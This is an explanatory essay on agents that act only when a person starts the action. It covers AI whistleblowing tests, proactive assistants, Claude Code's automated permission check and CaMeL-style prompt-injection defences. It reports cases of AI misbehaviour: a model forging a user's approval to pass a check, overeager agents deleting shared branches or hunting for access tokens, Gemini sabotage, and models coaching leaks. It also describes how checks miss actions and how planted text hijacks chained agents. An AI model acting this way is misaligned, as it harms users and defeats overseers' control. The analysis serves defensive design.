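False accusations would be common if serious wrongdoing is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent session in 10,000 involves a serious crime, and that a model reports 90 per cent of those sessions and 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones. In a million sessions, it would make 90 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. Someone could cause more false reports by planting documents for an agent to find. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistake in many organisations at once.

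Supporters of reporting can answer that a report isn't a conviction, and that investigators who check every lead might accept eleven false reports for each correct one if the crimes are serious enough. This answer is reasonable for a confidential report to a regulator, but much less so for one that also goes to a news organisation, as in the drug company scenario. Human whistleblowers make mistakes too, but they are far fewer, and they usually know the organisation well and can answer questions about what they saw.

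### What developers' rules allow

Anthropic's published position is that current models generally should not report wrongdoing on their own initiative, though it accepts that such reports could in principle prevent large-scale harm. Current models often see limited or skewed information and misunderstand it, and accidental leaks could seriously violate people's privacy. The system card for Fable 5.1 accordingly lists unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing among the concerning behaviours it measures, along with contacting third parties without the user's sanction.

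Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as quoted by Lynch and colleagues, also prohibits Claude from deceiving the people it answers to and from sabotaging or "secretly withholding full effort" on their tasks. Claude can openly refuse to help a wrongdoer without breaking these rules, but it should not obstruct that person in secret. This is close to how an amplify-only design treats wrongdoers.

OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. Lynch and colleagues note that Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini, so outsiders have no stated standard for judging the sabotage by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

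Anthropic's objection depends on how reliable models are today, so it weakens as they improve. It also leaves room for behaviour that falls between starting an action and amplifying one. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported a simulation in which Claude warned Anthropic's leaders that a new model appeared to have failed a safety test. A fictional version of chief executive Dario Amodei reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude kept raising it, then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing.

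Repeating a warning to the people in charge still counts as warning them. The coaching is harder to classify. Claude was amplifying the employee's action if she had already decided to report the matter and asked for help, but if Claude gave her the idea, it had in effect started the action and used her to carry it out. Lynch and colleagues count coaching people to disclose confidential information among the failures they studied.

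### When the AI shapes what the person wants

The fact that a person started an action is weaker evidence that they want it if an AI created the desire. The user really does give the instruction in this case, unlike in prompt injection, where an outsider plants text that passes for the user's instruction.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that doing what people intend isn't enough to make AI safe, because AI can change what they intend. For a system that tries to satisfy people's preferences, narrowing those preferences may be easier than satisfying them as they are. People might not notice, since they can feel in control of an action that something else selected. That feeling probably evolved from seeing outcomes follow actions.

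The paper supports this with simulations of people who learn from an AI's recommendations. The simulated AI was truthful and never coerced anyone, but small chance biases in its advice could still grow. When it could affect people's values, it changed those values drastically, even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. These simple simulations show that the process is possible, but they don't establish the paper's much stronger claim that systems aligned with human intent will converge on reducing human agency.

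Mitelut and colleagues address the objection that any sensible reading of people's intentions already includes keeping control of their lives. They reply that designers must make preserving agency a separate goal, with limits on how far an AI may influence people's values. They also want AI systems, rather than people, to do more of the judging of whether agency is at risk. A system built this way might refuse a request in order to protect the user's future choices. Such a refusal is compatible with an amplify-only rule, but it means the system partly decides what is good for the user.

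Evidence from real use suggests that severe cases exist but are rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for three ways a conversation could disempower someone: giving them false beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements, or leading them to act against their values. They found the potential for severely distorted beliefs, the most common severe type, in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

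Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner or prospect, and received complete messages with instructions on when to send them. Some of these conversations ran to more than 100 exchanges. This pattern nominally fits an amplify-only design, because the users asked for each message and apparently sent it themselves, with few changes or none. Yet some people who sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

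Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they usually couldn't observe users' values or later actions. They don't treat all deference as harmful, and someone who asks for help with a difficult message may get exactly what they wanted. But user satisfaction is a poor safeguard, because conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than the baseline. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may reflect changes in who gave feedback.

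A person's decision to start an action can be much weaker evidence that the action is right if the machine persuaded them to start it. In the invented example used earlier to support human starts, the action was right about 99 per cent of the time when a detector fired and a person independently started it. Suppose the machine now uses its detector to decide when to recommend the action, and its advice leads people to start it at 10 per cent of the wrong moments instead of 0.1 per cent. The action is then right only about 47 per cent of the time.

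### Who controls a machine that can act

Giving machines the power to act against wrongdoers creates another danger, because somebody has to define wrongdoing. An agent that reads every file and can write to the police could expose a fraud, but with different instructions it could report employees who are organising a union or citizens who criticise the government.

The experiments on reporting suggest that letting AI report wrongdoing on its own initiative would often favour the people who already have the most control. Models acted against wrongdoing mainly when their instructions gave them autonomy, and whoever deploys an agent usually writes those instructions. A dishonest employer could refuse to give the agent autonomy, or allow it only for monitoring staff. Models did report leaders in the simulations, but those leaders had given them the freedom to do so.

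A person can still misuse an AI that acts only when a human starts the action. Large crimes have usually needed many helpers, some of whom might refuse or expose the plan. If one person can start an action and AI agents can complete it, that check disappears. Anthropic's 2026 system card includes a measure of models' willingness to help with coups, election tampering and politically motivated surveillance.

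Declining restores part of the check, because if a machine refuses to help with a coup, the coup's leader needs people again. Whoever controls the machine can turn this power against others only by denying them service, so declining is the safest of the three powers to build in. The case for acting is strongest when the harm is catastrophic and would go ahead without the machine, but those are also the cases where a captured or mistaken machine could do the most damage.

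### Requiring two people to start an action

For the most dangerous actions, a design can require two people to start them, as some banks do for large payments. If one authorised person in 1,000 would misuse a power, and the two people decide independently, both would misuse it in about one pair in a million. But if the second person approves half of the first person's proposals, whatever they are, the figure rises to one in 2,000, which is only half the risk of letting one person act alone.

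The second person therefore has to do more than approve requests. Someone who skims them, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, would add almost no protection. In a better design, each person would separately enter the important details, such as a payment's recipient and amount, and the AI would act only if the entries matched. Ideally, the two would also have different managers and sources of information, because an AI that misleads one could otherwise easily mislead both.

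Using an AI as the second party doesn't guarantee independence. A model that is more likely to approve a request when more people back it is least useful when several people are colluding. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested how often models approved unsafe requests in a software task as more teammates backed the request. Claude Opus 5.5 approved 18 of 81 requests when one teammate backed them and 35 of 81 when four did. Claude Fable 5.1 was much less affected, approving none of 36 with one teammate and four of 36 with sixteen.

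Requiring two people to start an action suits actions that are rare, serious, hard to reverse and not urgent. If each person is available 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both are available only 81 per cent of the time. That would be too little for a defibrillator but acceptable for deleting a company's records. The requirement also works only against individuals, because a state-sponsored group like the one that misused Claude Code could supply a second operator.

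The machine must also be unable to supply either person's start itself. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found a case in which a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model passed the check with a made-up quotation from the user. Such attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, but a model that can forge one person's approval could also forge the second person's.

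## What counts as a human start for a language-model agent

It is often hard to tell whether a user started a language-model agent's action, even when everyone agrees on what the user typed. The case is much easier when a model forges the user's approval, because the user never gave it.

One sentence to an agent may set off hundreds of steps that the user never pictured, whereas pressing a brake pedal can only slow the car more or less sharply. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to get the shop's website working again. The agent reads the error logs, changes a setting, restarts the server and restores an old copy of the customer database, which wipes out the day's orders. The owner certainly started the repair, but whether the owner also started the restoration depends on how finely one divides the action, which the definition of an amplify-only design doesn't specify.

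### "Clean up old branches"

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its coding agents did something their users hadn't intended. In one example adapted from the log, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a piece of software, and programmers keep some on their own computers and others on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

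The request left four things open. "Old" could mean untouched for months or already merged into the main version. The branches could be the user's own or everyone's. They could be on the laptop or on the server. Cleaning up could mean deleting or archiving. With two options for each, the request could mean 16 jobs. Some are nearly harmless, because a deleted local branch is easy to recover if the server still has it. Others could destroy a colleague's work, and the agent picked one of these without asking.

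In another incident, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster of computers. The agent looked up the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had this kind of action in mind, but the agent guessed which job to delete, and that job could have belonged to someone else.

A third agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking for permission, searched the computer's settings and configuration files for other access tokens, which programs use much as people use passwords. The user had asked for a result that needed a login but had not asked the agent to look for other tokens, which may have been meant for different work.

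Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent takes a step in good faith towards the user's goal but without the user's authorisation. Such actions are hard to catch because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile and looks like sensible problem-solving taken too far. Anthropic distinguishes them from honest mistakes, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy, though the cancelled job has elements of both.

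The effects can be large. Anthropic reports two cases in which an automated check stopped Claude. In a long internal session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the small units into which a cluster divides its work, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In the other case, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

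### Three readings of the rule

The rule that a human must start every action could apply to each step an agent takes, to each kind of consequential step, or only to the task as a whole.

If the rule applies to each step, the agent may do only what the user has individually ordered. That removes most of the reason for having an agent, since a user who can name every command could type the commands instead. Developers therefore relax the rule by having the agent propose each step and the user approve it, as Claude Code used to require by default. The agent then chooses the steps and the user only approves them, even though this seems to be the strictest reading of the rule.

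Asking for approval at every step is also slow. If a task takes 300 steps and each prompt takes ten seconds to read and answer, the user spends 50 minutes on prompts, and the agent sits idle whenever the user is away. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad, and many allowed any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command.

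Approval fatigue leads users to approve many overeager actions that they could, in principle, catch by checking every step. A user who checks steps one at a time can also miss harm spread over several of them. The search for tokens consisted entirely of reading files, which coding agents do routinely, and an agent can write a harmless-looking script in one step and run it in the next.

Under a looser reading, the agent can take minor steps freely, but the user must have asked for each kind of step that could do real damage, such as deleting, paying, publishing or changing who has access. The automated check in Claude Code works roughly this way. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder, where the user can review and undo the changes. More than twenty default rules cover steps that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources or affect other people's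 work. For these, the check treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction.

The incidents show that such a rule has to cover many details. "Cancel my job" asks for a cancellation, so a rule about kinds of step would let the agent cancel the wrong job unless it also required the user to identify the target. The search for tokens changed nothing on the computer, so a rule that covered only changes would not apply to it. Anthropic has a separate rule against scanning for usable tokens. The rule also has to cover the destination, because sending code to the team's private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one could leak company secrets.

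If one step in twenty is consequential, users would answer at most 15 prompts for the 300-step task under this reading, or spend two and a half minutes of their time. They would answer fewer if the original request already named some of those steps. An automated check also makes errors. Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary steps from employees' sessions when it was introduced in March 2026. This is a fairly small nuisance because the agent can usually find another route after a wrong block.

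More seriously, the check let through 17 per cent of 52 real overeager actions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to shared code). The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the existing history, and the check decided that the request covered this. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

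On the loosest reading, an action has a human start if a person started the task it belongs to. This is what most people would understand by an agent that never acts without an instruction. It forbids an agent to write to customers just because it noticed a late delivery, and it adds no prompts or delay once a task has begun. The benefit of avoiding prompts may be considerable. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use the automated check instead of prompts complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, though enthusiastic users may have been more likely to switch. But this reading would permit every incident in Anthropic's log, because a person had started the task in each one.

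| What the agent did | Human starts each step | Human starts each consequential kind of step | Human starts only the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted shared branches after a request to clean up | Stopped, if the user reads the prompt | Stopped, unless "clean up" passes for permission to delete | Allowed |
| Guessed which job to cancel | Stopped, if the user notices the wrong name | Allowed, unless the user must also identify the job | Allowed |
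| Searched for other access tokens | Stopped, if the user sees where the file reads are leading | Stopped only if the rule covers reading as well as changing | Allowed |

The middle reading seems the best of the three because it keeps the agent useful and still limits the damage from a vague request. However, it gives up much of the simplicity that made the amplify-only rule attractive. An engineer can check whether a driver pressed a pedal without knowing what the driver wanted, but deciding whether "clean up old branches" covers deletion on the server means estimating what the user wanted. Horvitz's threshold depends on the same judgement, which the amplify-only rule was supposed to make unnecessary. When the agent is in doubt about a consequential step, the rule still requires it to ask, whereas Horvitz's approach lets it act on a guess if the expected benefit is large enough.

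Users could reduce the guessing by naming both the operation and the target, as in "delete the branches on my laptop that I have already merged". This works for people who know what is there, but many people hand over a task because they don't know.

### Schedules, outside events and other agents

All three readings assume that work is user-triggered, meaning that the agent acts directly on a person's request. A lot of agent work now begins in other ways. Event-triggered work begins when something happens, such as an email arriving. Agent-triggered work begins when the agent reviews the situation and concludes that something needs doing. Whatever the trigger, the agent may stop at preparing the work, suggest it to the user, or execute it.

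| | Prepares | Suggests | Executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-triggered | Drafts a letter on request | Lists flights on request | Books the flight the user chose |
| Event-triggered | Drafts a reply when a client writes | Alerts the user when a fare drops | Files each invoice as it arrives |
| Agent-triggered | Drafts a proposal nobody asked for | Suggests dropping an unused subscription | Cancels the subscription |

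An amplify-only design allows everything in the top row and forbids the agent to cancel the subscription. The cells between are harder to settle.

A scheduled task is the mildest case. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, an agent for long office jobs, has Scheduled Tasks that can run once, at set times, when an event occurs or when something the agent monitors has changed. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* gives, as one example, checking dashboards each morning and sending a summary of what changed. The user has chosen both the action and the time, so this is a human start that takes effect later, like setting an alarm clock. If the user instead told the agent to deal with whatever had come up each morning, the agent would choose the actions, so the work would be agent-triggered even though it ran on a timetable.

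But if a human start can take effect later, almost any machine's action might count as human-started, and the rule would forbid almost nothing. Someone who buys a car with automatic emergency braking has in a sense ordered it to brake whenever a crash is near, and a patient who accepts an implanted defibrillator has ordered every future shock. A reasonable test is whose judgement determines when to act. A scheduler set for eight o'clock only checks the time, while a defibrillator has to assess whether a heart rhythm is dangerous, and is sometimes wrong. The more interpretation a condition needs, the weaker the claim that the person who set it started the action.

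An agent triggered by an outside event may have to use its own judgement. ChatGPT Work, for example, can update a presentation when new feedback arrives by email. Recognising an email takes little judgement, but deciding which emails count as feedback takes some, and deciding what to change takes more. The user also no longer controls how often the agent acts. A colleague who sends forty comments could set off forty updates, so an amplify-only version would need a daily limit on runs to replace the limit that human attention normally provides. It would also have to let the email determine only when the agent acts, because if the email can determine what the agent does, its sender has started the action.

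An agent working on a large task may pass parts of it to other agents. Anthropic points out that the second agent receives the first agent's order in place of a user's message, so whatever the order asks for looks fully authorised. If that order counted as a human start, any agent could evade the rule by getting another to act for it. Authority therefore has to come from the original request, and each handoff can narrow it but not widen it. Anthropic runs its check when the first agent hands over the work, because the assignment is still recognisable then as an agent's choice.

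Delegation also multiplies the number of steps. If an agent starts five others and each of those starts five more, there are 31 agents, and at 100 steps each they take 3,100 steps in response to one sentence from the user. A limit on steps per human start does little unless it covers the whole group. The user's restrictions can also get lost when one agent hands a task to another. If each handover independently has a 95 per cent chance of passing them on correctly, they have only an 81 per cent chance of surviving four handovers.

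Standing instructions have a different weakness, which is that they can go out of date. Suppose that in any month there is a 3 per cent chance that a user stops wanting what they asked for and forgets to tell the agent. After a year, the probability that the instruction still reflects their wishes is 0.97¹², or about 69 per cent. The user did start the process, but their instruction is now much weaker evidence that they want the next payment or email than it was on the first day. An expiry date would help, as would having the agent ask again before doing anything consequential.

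Memory makes the problem worse, because an agent may later treat a passing remark as an instruction. Suppose a user mentions in March that a friend has a nut allergy. The agent should use that fact if the user asks it to plan a dinner in September, but it shouldn't take the remark as a request to plan one.

### Muse, Dots and Claude Duet

In the autumn of 2026, three large AI companies released assistants that are meant to begin work without being asked. Each tells users that they stay in control, but their rules differ.

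Meta (2026) introduced Muse in September. Once a person shares a goal, Muse helps them plan and then advances the work by itself, which can include filling in forms and negotiating. It also makes unprompted suggestions and can act on details the person mentioned only once. For example, it can turn a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Muse checks with the person before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Users also set its access to each app, such as whether it may send email or only read it.

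A separate agent called Sentinel controls everything Muse sends to the internet. It can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, which is a sensible way to deal with instructions that may go out of date. Muse doesn't ask again before doing lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised, because Meta's executives worried that people would approve constant requests by reflex. Meta's announcement doesn't name any action that Muse will refuse outright.

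OpenAI launched its version, Dots, on 29 September, and calls them "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that each dot works on a separate cloud machine, with plugins for over 4,000 apps. A dot can monitor ongoing work and either suggest the next steps or complete them. Users give a dot goals and define what it may do on its own, partly through Custom Rules (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). A separate check runs before a dot acts.

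By December, OpenAI had extended Dots to its cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says dots will find ways to help "before you ask". For example, a dot might notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal. It might also find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. Purchases through OpenAI's Wallet need stronger approval. The user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan (OpenAI, *release notes*, 2026).

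On 21 October, Anthropic opened a small preview of Claude Duet to paying US subscribers who join a waiting list. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), Duet sends a short brief each morning, monitors the user's connected apps and gets in touch only when something needs attention. It also carries out tasks on request and checks with the user before acting on their behalf.

Duet has the most explicit limits of the three. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* that Duet asks before sending potentially sensitive messages, making payments or deleting information, and shows the user the exact content and recipients. Payments and new accounts need approval every time, so no standing instruction can cover them. Duet may not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or enter someone else's account, even if the user approves.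 It also has instructions never to share passwords or full card numbers, even on request. Routines that run in the background follow the same rules.

Duet needs the user's explicit consent before it sends health or financial details in a message, but if the user starts the action by telling Duet to send them, that instruction can count as consent. Someone who tells Duet to email their test results to a doctor has already said what to send and to whom, so a further prompt would add little. For payments, Anthropic asks for approval even when the user requested the payment, so Duet is stricter here than an amplify-only design would have to be.

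### Preparing unasked, executing on approval

Roughly, the companies all have the assistant prepare work unasked and execute it once a human approves. This arguably follows the amplify-only rule. An unsent draft changes nothing outside the agent's workspace, and if only executed steps count as actions, a human has approved every action. Shneiderman accepted a good deal of automation "below the table" on similar grounds.

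But approving an action differs from starting it, and here the assistant has done most of what starting involves. In the refund example, the dot noticed the price, decided it mattered, found the remedy and chose when to raise it, and the user only said yes. As with the CERN assistant, nothing goes ahead without a human act, but the machine determines how many proposals there are, and approving an action is weaker evidence of wanting it than starting it would be. So the formula replaces the amplify-only rule with a weaker one.

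If the user had asked the dot, in one sentence, to watch the television's price and prepare a refund request if it fell, the same work would have followed the rule, because it would have completed something the user started. The steps and the result would have been the same, but the user would have pictured the refund beforehand and chosen this purchase rather than everything in their inbox.

Preparation can also cause harm. Looking for a cheaper internet contract may mean giving an address to several companies. Negotiating the sale of a car, which Meta lists among Muse's uses, means making offers that a buyer may rely on before anyone approves a final price. Choosing what to show the user also has consequences. Dotson (2026), in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*, notes that the preview version might misread a thread or misjudge what is urgent. A user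 who relies on the morning brief may never see a message it left out, and no approval prompt would reveal the omission.

The products don't fully keep to the formula. Muse carries on with lower-risk tasks that the user has authorised before, and a dot can complete next steps as well as suggest them. Siegler (2026), an investor who tested Muse and Dots, observes in *Profoundly Proactive* that many early adopters already let their agents do certain tasks automatically in the background. Each task probably becomes automatic for a reasonable reason, because the user has approved it ten times and sees no point in an eleventh prompt. Some of the misses in Anthropic's check followed the same pattern, with an earlier approval taken as consent to a new action.

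Siegler makes the best case for giving up the amplify-only rule. People who can ask an assistant for anything often can't think what to ask for, and they put off tedious jobs until it is too late. An assistant that waits to be asked will never mention the $300. Both observations fit the experiments in which students hardly used help they had to request. Abandoning the rule does little harm where a suggestion is easy to ignore and a mistake is easy to undo. Participants in the Proactivity-Gym study overwhelmingly accepted help that an agent had prepared overnight. The rule matters more for deletions, payments and messages to other people, which are roughly the actions for which all three companies ask for approval.

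### Whether the model stays inside the boundary

A model has to stay inside whatever boundary the company draws. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists measures for models used inside the company, including close monitoring and alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A developer can also hold a model back. OpenAI's personal agent, dots, runs on GPT-6 Astra, and the company did not roll out its latest model, which is the subject of a video in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

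Testing matters more for an always-on assistant, which has far more chances to overstep than a chatbot that waits for each question. The tests also have to cover honesty, because a user can correct an agent that oversteps only if it truthfully reports what it did.

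## How the rule can be built into a language-model agent

Tests can show whether a model tends to stay within its boundary, but to enforce the boundary, a developer can check each action before it runs, control which text can trigger an action, or train the model not to initiate actions.

### Checking each action before it runs

The best-documented example is auto mode, the automated check that replaced most permission prompts in Claude Code. It combines fixed rules with a second language model that approves actions. The fixed rules let the agent edit files inside the project folder and use a list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. Users can add their own rules to this list, but Anthropic disables any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would then skip the check. The second model reviews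 everything else, including shell commands, web requests and instructions to other agents.

The second model first answers only yes or no on whether to block a step, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is yes, it looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary steps, and the second pass cut this to 0.4 per cent. Auto mode stops the agent and calls in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At 8.5 per cent, a harmless 300-step task would run into about 25 wrong blocks, so it would probably not finish unattended.

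The second pass also lets more overeager actions through. The first pass alone missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 real overeager actions, while the two passes together missed 17 per cent. More than half of the misses were therefore actions that the first pass had stopped and the second released. If an agent attempts five overeager actions and the two-pass check has an independent 17 per cent chance of missing each, it catches all five only 39 per cent of the time (0.83⁵).

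The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could produce a persuasive reason for a bad action. It removes the tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Adding both back made the check worse at catching overeager actions. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest overeager ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. If the agent cancels a job by a number the user never mentioned, the chosen design can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented.

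The check reads the user's messages on the principle that "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise". This is close to an amplify-only rule for consequential steps. The check is also instructed to judge a command by what it does rather than how it looks, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the check examines the script.

The check can refuse a handover from one agent to another. When the results come back, it reviews everything the second agent did, because text that agent read may have hijacked it. If something looks wrong, the check adds a warning to the results but still delivers them, so the last safeguard is the first agent's judgement.

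*Ajar* (2026), which measures how much different defences leave open, shows that auto mode's decisions depend heavily on what the user says. When the researchers used the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, to get the agent to propose test actions, auto mode denied some of them. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action. This is what an amplify-only rule should do with an honest user, but it gives no protection against a dishonest one, or against a user who pastes in a stranger's text without reading it. Anthropic has since described one exception, which is that the check should never approve sending code or secrets outside, even on request. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

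*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode, and used tasks that deliberately left the user's authorisation unclear. According to a third-party summary by OwnYourAI, the test covered 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81 per cent of those it should have stopped, largely because file edits never reached the check. The figure is second-hand and comes from cases designed to be hard, so it is weak evidence of how auto mode performs in ordinary work. But the gap in the check follows from the design, which exempts edits in the project folder on the assumption that the user can undo them. An edit can still do damage if another program acts on the file before anyone reviews it.

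Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the check more information, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, which is evidence that the improvement was not limited to known cases.

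The August 2026 comparison of flagged sessions comes closest to evidence about harm in ordinary use. Anthropic had a model grade each flagged session from May and June on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of the harm, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The figures of 6.3 per cent for manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent for auto mode cover only harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Manually approved sessions had the higher figure at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

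These are shares of flagged sessions only, so if auto mode sessions were flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, harm per session would be higher in auto mode. They might be, since auto mode lets an agent work for longer, although a longer session also gets more done. The sample also included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The comparison can't establish how much better auto mode is than the prompts it replaced, but it makes it unlikely that auto mode is dramatically worse. That fits the experiment in which paid testers approved most dangerous commands.

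Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, but most will probably use the default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan, and a project's own settings file can't switch it on. This restriction is sensible because people often download projects that strangers wrote, and a stranger's file shouldn't determine how much an agent may do.

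### Controlling which text can start an action

That detail is a small example of using provenance, a record of where an instruction came from. The larger problem is prompt injection. If an agent obeys text planted in a web page, email or file, an outsider can start an action, even though the user started the task.

Auto mode deals with this partly by scanning what the agent reads and adding a warning to suspicious text. Anthropic reports very good results against such attacks, but Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about them for years, wants more independent confirmation. The scanner has to recognise an attack to flag it, and attackers can keep rewording an attack until it gets through.

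CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, doesn't depend on recognising attacks. *CaMeLoT* (2026) briefly describes how it works. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a complete plan as a small program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and calls the tools. Whenever the plan needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a separate reading model with no tools. The reading model returns a value, such as a date, and the planning model never sees the text.

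Suppose a user asks an agent to find the dentist's latest email and put the appointment in the calendar. The plan has three steps: find the email, extract the date and create the entry. If the email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox, it may fool the model that reads the email, but that model can't add steps to the plan, so the worst result is a wrong date in the calendar.

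Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity, and no check based on a model's judgement can guarantee it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the property for agents as confining the system to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Text that the agent reads later can determine which planned branch it follows, but can't add a new one.

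Planted text can still change the values used in a step, and the harm can range from a wrong date to a stolen payment. CaMeL labels each value with its sources and with who may read it, and the interpreter applies policies to these labels before each tool call. For example, a policy could refuse any payment whose account number didn't come from the user. Somebody has to write these policies, and they work only as well as the labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge a criticism that the existing interpreter can fail to detect when a value depends indirectly on untrusted text.

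CaMeL also doesn't stop the planning model from doing more than the user asked. If the user says "clean up old branches", the planning model can write a program that deletes everyone's branches from the server, and the interpreter will run it. CaMeL ensures that only the user and the planning model can start an action, which corresponds to the loosest reading of the amplify-only rule. It does make a stricter reading easier to apply, because the user can inspect the full plan before anything happens.

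### What a fixed plan costs

An agent that plans before it reads any data can't change its plan in response to what it finds. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on 112 tasks about industrial equipment, in which one agent coordinates four specialist agents. With CaMeL in every agent, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The drop varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5 to 82.1 per cent, Claude Fable 5 from 88.4 to 67.0 per cent, and the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, from 64.3 to 20.5 per cent.

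Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. In other cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and supplied data for nearby dates instead, and the plan continued with the substitution undetected. These tests used no policies on values, so a version that also guarded payments and private data might complete even fewer tasks.

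*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a greater loss of usefulness. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks, none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the defence that the paper introduces, completed 59. Its developers had less reason to get the best out of CaMeL than out of their own system, and adapting software for a new test can break it. This loss evidently depends a lot on the model and the set-up.

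Working through a screen is harder still, because an agent normally looks at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise. The plans needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with five calls and four branches for AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the system completed 28 per cent of 109 tasks at the first attempt and 57 per cent in at least one of five attempts. More branches also give an attacker more options, because a deceptive page can mislead the model that reads the screen, so that the agent follows a branch the attacker prefers. The team tried two extra defences against this, and both failed in some cases.

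Foerster and colleagues also identify tasks that no fixed plan can handle, because the necessary steps are in untrusted text. If a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a client's email, the user wants the email to start actions. A strict provenance rule forbids this, so however well the agent plans, it would have to refuse the task or ask the user to approve the steps.

### Orders passed between agents

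Provenance can also get lost when agents give each other orders. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. Every agent followed its own rules, but text planted in the database travelled inside the summary to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole order as its user's instruction, wrote a new plan based on it and sent the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

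The team proves that this weakness is general, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for. If an agent can read untrusted text and then write an order that includes it, some request will lead it to do so, and the receiving agent's plan will then depend on the untrusted text. To remedy this, they split each order into an instruction, which may not contain anything a tool has returned, and a separate set of values that the receiving planner can use but not read.

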